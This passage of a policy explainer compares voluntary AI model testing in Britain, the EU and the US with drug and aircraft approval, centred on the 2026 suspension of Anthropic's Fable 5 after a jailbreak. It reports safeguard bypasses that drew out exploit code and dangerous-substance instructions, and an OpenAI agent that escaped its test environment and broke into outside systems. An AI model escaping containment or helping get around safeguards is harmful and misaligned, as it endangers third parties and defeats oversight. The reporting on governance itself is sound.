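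UK AISI had switched safeguards off, so its results do not show how often those safeguards would fail. OpenAI says the institute also did this in an earlier cyber test. To estimate the risk from the released product, a government would also need tests with the safeguards on and evidence about who was trying to misuse the product.

Zero Energy could also have *understated* the danger. UK AISI said that better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive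 Capabilities*. Because some features of the test made the attack easier and others made it harder, the success rate cannot be converted into a probability of harm.

The institutes have acknowledged this gap since their first joint reports. In 2024, they wrote that evidence of how people used and misused released models would help them interpret their tests. They also proposed "human uplift" studies in laboratories and planned more extensive tests after release. Even those tests could miss harms so rare that they appear only among millions of users.

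UK AISI has also responded by changing its tests. The next version of Zero Energy will have better network isolation and two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside, so that staff can test separately how a model gets in and what it does afterwards. On 1 October 2026, UK AISI described recent security improvements to its evaluations and the work that remained. Later that month, it published technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

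Governments can act on a test result even if it leaves the probability of harm uncertain. After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC advised organisations to take offline any old systems they could not properly monitor or update. It also told them to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

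## How does testing without power to block a release compare with approving drugs and aircraft?

In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the product's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze, and it killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approving AI models much as governments approve aircraft, compares AI today with drug development in the 1930s because AI developers still choose whether to test their products before selling them.

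A company cannot sell a new drug or airliner in the United States until a regulator approves it, but an AI developer there or in Britain can generally choose to release a model even if nobody has examined it.

### Drugs

After the Massengill deaths, Congress passed a law in 1938 that made companies send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But if the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling. The Gottheimer bill would treat a missed government deadline on an AI model the same way.

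The 1938 law controlled the sale of new drugs but did little to control their use before approval. This weakness became clear after Merrell applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, repeatedly asked for better evidence, which restarted the review period each time. Meanwhile, doctors in Europe and Australia discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. The FDA never approved the application, but Merrell had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to American doctors for "investigational" use. *Certified Safe* puts the number of affected births in the United States at 17. The period between an AI model's first internal use and its public release leaves a similar gap.

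In 1962, Congress amended the law to require FDA approval before anyone could sell a drug. A drug could no longer go on sale just because the FDA had not objected. The agency had 180 days to decide. Companies had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The amendments also strengthened the FDA's control over human trials and generally required researchers to get patients' consent.

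A company now goes through these steps:

1. It tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials. The trials can begin after 30 days unless the FDA stops them.
2. It gives the drug to a small group, often of healthy volunteers, to study safety and dosage.
3. It tries the drug on up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has.
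4. It runs larger trials, often with thousands of patients, that compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.
5. It applies for approval. FDA staff examine the data, may inspect the trial sites and factory, and decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the stated use.

A drug company pays for its own trials and produces most of the evidence. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. After approval, the company needs permission to advertise a new use or make a major manufacturing change, and the FDA continues to monitor the drug's effects.

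### Aircraft

An airliner needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which confirms that its design meets federal safety rules. The manufacturer and the FAA first settle which rules apply. The manufacturer then shows that the design complies with each one, using calculations, laboratory tests or test flights, and the FAA decides whether the evidence is good enough. The process usually takes five to nine years for a new type. Each finished aircraft also needs its own certificate.

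Many aircraft certification rules are precise. The manufacturer of an airliner with more than 44 seats must show that everyone on board can get out within 90 seconds using no more than half the exits. Engineers commonly aim to keep the chance of a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft below one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA can write special conditions for a design feature that the rules do not cover.

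The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part itself, so it authorises some manufacturers to approve much of the work on its behalf. The people who judge whether a design complies may therefore work for the manufacturer.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can go wrong. Legally, the MAX was a modified version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, so Boeing did not have to certify the whole design again. The MAX had larger engines that changed how it handled, and Boeing added software that relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down automatically. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but some FAA staff assessing the aircraft did not know about the change.

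The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings triggered the plane's flight-control software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. A House of Representatives committee later blamed the FAA for delegating too much to Boeing, among other failures. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

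The FAA had the power to refuse the certificate but did not understand the design well enough to know that it should. The British institute is closer to the opposite position, because its staff run their own tests and may understand a dangerous ability well but cannot block a release.

Legal power did matter after the crashes. Other countries grounded the MAX first, but the FAA followed and kept it out of service for 20 months while Boeing changed the software and pilots' training. *Certified Safe* points to the FAA's record as a success, with only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That count excludes the MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines, and predates the January 2025 collision near Washington that killed 67 people. Flying is still very safe, but the American count understates the harm a certification failure can cause in other countries.

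### What UK AISI can and cannot do

UK AISI tests models only by agreement, so it cannot require a developer to provide a version without safeguards or to allow more time for testing. The developer does not have to prove anything to the institute before release, and the model does not have to meet any legal standard.

One advantage the institute has over the FDA is that its own staff run the tests, while the FDA relies mostly on trials that companies run. But after a bad result the staff can only warn the developer, advise ministers and publish their findings. The developer can also change the model later without having it retested.

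MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or "action when public and company safety assessments differ". An approval agency exists largely to settle such disagreements.

### Disputed and missing access

In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the institute access to their newest models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had come close. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Meta's Nick Clegg objected to companies having to satisfy every country separately. Politico's account may be consistent with the institute's statement in February that pre-deployment testing had begun, since testing could have begun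 with one cooperative developer.

Another dispute followed Google's public release of an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI accusing Google DeepMind of breaking promises it had made at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Those promises included explaining what part governments and other outsiders played in testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that UK AISI and other outside testers had checked the model. Its reply left unclear whether UK AISI had tested the model before the March release.

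The government does little to clear up such questions. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models. He replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The clearest failure came that September, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told MPs that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access.

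Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official told Politico that the policy covered every new frontier model. But OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in early September, so either the companies applied the policy differently or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

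De Zoete said the institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. That may be enough for researchers who want to know how fast AI is advancing, but not for a regulator that had to approve each product.

Access had resumed by October. Narayan said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list them all. He conceded that a country relying on other people's technology had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would last, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

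A British legal right of access might not have prevented the September problem, because a company facing a British demand and a conflicting White House request could have chosen not to offer its model in Britain. But a legal right would have made that choice visible and let the government keep an untested model off the British market.

### Britain's promise of binding rules

The Labour government promised such rules soon after it took office, in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation. It said it would seek to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". In January 2025 the government said it would shortly consult on binding rules and define the institute's role in law, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).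 It said the purpose was to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, so even this plan may not have included a power to stop a release.

By July 2025 ministers had shifted their emphasis to existing regulators. When an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, a minister replied that those regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). There was still no bill or consultation about 20 months after the King's Speech, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*.

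The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, did not introduce an AI bill either. In August 2026 Narayan said ministers would consider binding rules if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety* reports. In October he told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control, but had no power to enforce this. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the government's accompanying pledges contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*.

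A week later, on 19 October, the government proposed adding an AI clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Readers of the clause describe it differently. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that ministers would have broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their products and penalise those that did not comply. Miller, writing from an AI security firm in *Cyber security*, described a narrower power to gather information after someone loses oversight or control of an AI agent. During the Commons debate in late November, an MP asked a minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and the minister said he might have to write to the MP with one.

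The government said it wanted to understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring, which fits Miller's reading better. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that ministers would also have to consult the industry and write secondary legislation. On either reading, the clause could give the government useful powers over some AI suppliers, but neither writer says that a model would need official approval before release.

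Other proposals went further. Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments on statutory powers for the institute, and backbench MPs wanted a "kill switch" that would let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency. The government rejected the kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. At the end of November, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI and a push for international agreement. The promise of July 2024 had still not led to a law governing the release of frontier models.

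### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Office is a testing agency with legal powers but no approval system. It is part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

The strictest rules apply to models that could pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

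The office can evaluate a model if the developer's documents do not show whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access for an evaluation is also grounds for a fine.

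But a developer does not need the office's approval to release a model. The Commission can restrict a model once it has grounds to act, which may be after millions of people have started using the model. If people have already downloaded it, a recall may achieve little.

| | US drug approval | US aircraft certification | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove what? | The company must show that the drug is safe and effective | The manufacturer must show that the design meets the rules | The developer need not prove anything to the institute | The developer must meet its legal duties; the Commission must establish a breach before fining it |
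| What is the standard? | Benefits outweigh risks for a stated use | Detailed safety rules, often with numerical limits | No standard for release | Broad duties to assess and reduce risk |
| Who produces the evidence? | Mostly the company | Mostly the manufacturer, whose staff may also approve some of it | The institute, using a model the developer lends it | Mostly the developer; the office can run its own tests |
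| Who may say no? | The FDA, before sale | The FAA, before service | Only the developer | The Commission, usually after release |
| What happens after a change? | Major changes and new advertised uses need approval | Major design changes need approval | The developer decides whether to offer the model again | The developer must keep its risk assessment current; the office can test again |

Legal powers may also have the drawback that developers delay or withhold models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that this happened to 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Stricter EU rules may explain some of the difference, but they cannot explain the delays in Britain, which had no dedicated AI law.

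### Are AI models enough like drugs and aircraft?

The FDA can compare a drug's benefits with its risks because it knows what the drug is for. It may approve a cancer treatment with terrible side effects but would reject a headache pill with the same ones. A general model has no single use to judge. British officials have used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, but attackers want the same ability so they can break in. A regulator who learns from a test that a model is good at finding vulnerabilities still cannot tell whether releasing it would do more good than harm.

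Like model testing, drug approval does not control every use, because American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions the FDA never considered. But patients need a doctor's prescription for most powerful drugs. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses, and often nobody with professional training decides who gets it.

Aircraft certification relies on physics and decades of accident investigations. AI testers have no equivalent of the rule that an airliner must be able to be evacuated within 90 seconds, and *Certified Safe* itself lists the lack of complete requirements and reliable experiments among the main obstacles to approving models. The pace of releases is another obstacle. Certifying an airliner takes years, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

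Supporters of approval can answer that regulators in other industries did not wait for perfect standards. The US government issued its first aircraft type certificate in 1927, when aviation engineering was still crude. After Congress required proof that drugs worked, the FDA wrote rules on human trials in 1963 and defined an adequate, well-controlled study in 1970. It also reviewed more than 3,000 products that had entered the market under the old law and found about a third of them ineffective. Companies had much more reason to produce good evidence once they could not sell without it.

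This history weakens the argument that AI approval must wait until the science has matured. But researchers had been running randomised trials of medicines since the 1940s, so Congress was requiring wider use of a method that already worked. No AI test can yet predict how much harm a model will cause across all its uses. Requiring approval would therefore be easier to justify if it covered only a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, than if it meant judging whether a model is safe in general.

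### The informal force of a bad result

A government can influence a release without the power to forbid it. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commons business committee how they would respond to a warning from UK AISI or the security services, according to the Polish news report *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* (TVN24). OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said the company would investigate immediately and could pause training or deployment. Lord Booth Smith, for Anthropic, said it would withdraw a model if an agency gave it convincing evidence that the model was dangerous. Both said companies cannot always switch off models that others host.

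Under these promises, the company still decides whether the evidence is convincing. One member of the House of Lords claimed that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch, including ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic released it anyway (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). If so, the release was not necessarily reckless, because Anthropic may have fixed these weaknesses or relied on other protections, but Anthropic itself judged whether those measures were good enough.

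A bad result may have more effect if the developer's own safety policy requires a specific response, though the company can rewrite the policy. A government can also refuse to buy a model, which would matter most to developers that depend on public contracts. Publishing the result might deter private customers too, but only if the government does so before they commit to the model.

Developers sometimes slow down without being ordered to. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of work on its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. Burnham had spoken to him about the risks two days earlier. It is unclear whether that conversation or any government test influenced the decision, and Anthropic could choose how long the delay would last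 and the conditions for ending it.

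## What happened in 2026 when the US government wanted to hold models back?

In June 2026 the US government imposed restrictions that forced two Anthropic models offline three days after their release, and then asked OpenAI to limit the launch of one of its models. The government had no law for approving AI models. Earlier that month President Trump had signed an executive order whose testing scheme explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

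### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The testing scheme is in section 3 of the order, which was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave agencies 60 days to do two things. The first was to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that decision after consulting White House officials and CISA, the cybersecurity agency.

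The second was to design a voluntary framework with AI companies. Under the framework, a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose which partners get early access.

The order sets no minimum testing period. It also doesn't specify which results should delay a model, or assign any official a decision when the 30 days end.

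Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits what agencies can build using section 3, but section 5 expressly preserves their powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA would both set the standard and judge models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The paper proposed that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for choosing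 trusted partners.

### Fable 5's first four days

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

Fable had already gone through government testing. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours red-teaming the safeguards, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. This is compatible with the claim in the House of Lords that UK AISI got around some of Fable's safeguards before launch, because a jailbreak can work on some requests but not most.

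A source close to Anthropic told Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government about the planned release several times and the government did not object. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a way to get past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted the government that night or the next morning.

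Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to an Anthropic source, the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Anthropic did not take them down, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by News Times. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, and Fable was offline by about 10 p.m.

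### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick's letter did not explain what the danger was. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

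In July, Jeffrey Kessler gave Congress a more formal explanation. Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said CAISI was responsible for assessments.

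Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials were worried about China getting access to Mythos, which may have been another reason for the controls. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this concern in its conversations with the company about the jailbreak and the controls.

Anthropic made three main objections. The first was that the jailbreak was minor. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

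If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that people defending their own systems would ask. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls. But Anthropic had given Moussouris the report and had run the comparison with other models itself. Officials could also reasonably worry that someone who had found one way past the safeguards might find a more serious one, though they published no evidence that anyone had.

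Anthropic's second objection was that no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak. The company wrote that recalling every model with a narrow weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments". No agreed standard existed for which jailbreaks were serious enough to justify a recall.

The third objection was to how the government made the decision. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Lutnick's letter fell far short of that, with no published standard or detailed explanation.

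### A power from export law

Lutnick did not use Executive Order 14409 to stop Fable. He sent Anthropic what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter:

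- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security;
- a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military intelligence service will get or use an item.

BIS did not have to consult other departments formally before sending the letter. It usually reviews licence applications with the State, Defense and Energy departments, but Kessler said that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the same process.

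The legal basis was weak in several places. The military-intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. It was also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable gets answers to questions without receiving the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the technology.

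BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software through the cloud was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that at least some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers, a practice Anthropic has warned about. But under the regulations, potential access to a technology is not the same as releasing it.

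On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. A week later the department withdrew the controls.

Export law was also an awkward way to recall a product. Lutnick's order did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans, so a company that could reliably check citizenship might have kept its model available to them. The order did not depend on Anthropic's participation in testing either. Anthropic received the letter even though it had cooperated, and a developer that had never shown a model to CAISI could have received the same one.

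### How Fable came back

Lutnick eased the restrictions on 26 June. He allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees, but kept the controls on Fable. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

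On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day. The company had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and Fable passed those to an older model. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

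That is hard to reconcile with Kessler's suggestion that a CAISI assessment led to the order. Both could be true if the safeguards were very strong but still not strong enough for a model as capable as Mythos. But Anthropic is the source for CAISI's view of the safeguards, and the government did not say exactly what had changed its mind.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

1. **Earlier access.** Government partners would get expanded access, before broad release, to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security. They would also get the safeguards, and Anthropic would assign technical staff to work with the testers.
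2. **Faster warnings.** The company would quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials, and share the new safeguards for testing.
3. **Joint research.** It would set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide computing power for testing.
4. **A common standard.** It would work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

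Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity score for jailbreaks. The proposed score measures how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's description of the Amazon technique is right, the technique would have scored very low on how much it added to existing tools.

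Anthropic had reasons to settle. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that investors would have worried about a government that could switch off its models at any time.

### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still under restrictions, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. A source said officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted all the relevant parts of government to have tested and approved it.

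OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer", and cited a Bloomberg report that there would be 20 partners at first. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) was milder, saying that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept good tools from people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks.

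The government's request may not have been the only reason for the slow launch. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions, fell below the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. But OpenAI said it was phasing the release partly because tests could not capture every way people might use the model.

CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", but a White House official denied it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). A week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump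 administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Holding American models back may also do less for security if foreign models are just as capable. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* cites two security evaluations that found Chinese AI systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, warned that restricting access to America's best models could undermine Trump's strategy for winning the AI race. Other critics objected more to the lack of clear rules than to government involvement.

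### Fewer public reports

As the government became more involved in model releases, it published less about its testing. On 11 May, less than a week after announcing CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, the Commerce Department removed the details from its website, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The Wall Street Journal later reported that White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they completed the executive order.

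According to the same Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. CAISI continued testing internally. Some people in the administration saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over model evaluation, and thought the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI and other companies defended CAISI's role.

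There is a clear reason for secrecy when a report might show attackers what a model can do. But CAISI, a civilian agency, could previously share findings with other researchers. In late June, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter in which he urged the administration to let CAISI publish its research where possible, arguing that it helped companies building models and tests.

In November CAISI, by then called CAISSI, still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the agency's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence.

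The testing framework that officials finished in August was also secret. In September the administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The administration then withheld key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the framework was as voluntary as the order had promised.

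### Testing in America first, and the September accord

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American testers see new models before UK AISI did. The executive order may help explain why. It does not mention foreign testers, but it provides for government access before "other trusted partners" get a model, and officials may have counted UK AISI among them. Like the request to limit GPT-5.6, this request changed who could use a model and when, without any published legal order.

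On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord moves away from the summer's case-by-case approvals by relying on companies and their auditors to check compliance.

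### Had voluntary testing become a form of permission?

One person familiar with the Fable order told Axios that it had created "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would not dare defy the White House. An administration official said any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the government. Asked in Congress how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler said developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. A company that hears this from the head of the export-control agency may well treat a voluntary test as compulsory.

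In the White House's view, companies made their own decisions and the government gave advice. The text of the executive order and some of the events support this. Anthropic launched Fable without formal approval and at first refused to withdraw it. The government did not punish Anthropic for avoiding tests, since Anthropic had taken part in them. OpenAI agreed to a short delay, which it thought was the quickest way to a full launch. Both companies had their models on general sale within weeks.

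Anthropic's experience weakens the White House's reading. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw a model, it refused, and a few hours later it faced criminal penalties if it let foreigners use the model. When OpenAI received its own request less than two weeks later, it may have sincerely wanted a cautious launch, but it also knew what could follow a refusal.

For the most capable models that summer, developers needed something close to permission but did not get the protections a licence normally gives. A company with a licence knows what standard it had to meet and can usually keep selling unless the authority follows a set procedure to revoke it. Anthropic had its model tested, heard no objection, launched it and lost it three days later. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in Transformer, argues that America's system for vetting models has little influence over outcomes. The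 Fable case suggests that political officials had much more influence than the testers did.

It is less clear whether this lasted beyond July, because the August framework is secret. The bill that Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced in November would replace some of the informal pressure with legal duties. A stronger test of whether companies still had a choice would come if one released a model after the government had asked it not to. Neither case in summer 2026 provides that test, because the government did not object to Fable before its launch and OpenAI agreed to wait.

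## What would a licence to release a model add?

Unlike the improvised restrictions of summer 2026, a licensing law would name an authority and list the conditions for release. Voluntary testing lets a developer release a model that no official has examined, but the law would block the release until the authority granted a licence.

### Licences for developers, training runs and releases

A government could require a licence for the company itself, for a particular training run, or for the release of a finished model.

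| What needs the licence | What the authority would examine | What a refusal could prevent | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Security, risk procedures and past incidents | Frontier work by a careless or poorly protected company | A dangerous model from a well-run company |
| A training run | The plan, forecasts of the model's abilities and protection against theft | The creation of a model that nobody is ready to control | Abilities that nobody forecast |
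| A release | The finished model, its safeguards and the plan for access | Public access to a model that did badly in tests | Theft, leaks and internal accidents before release |

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment during an evaluation and broke into several outside systems, including those of the AI software platform Hugging Face. One of the models it used was an internal prototype, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A release licence would not have covered the prototype, because OpenAI had not released it, but a licence for the developer or the training run could have included rules on containing such tests.

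But officials have to grant or refuse a training licence before there is a finished model to test. They would have to rely on smaller models and forecasts, and models sometimes have abilities their developers did not expect.

### Two designs for a licensing system

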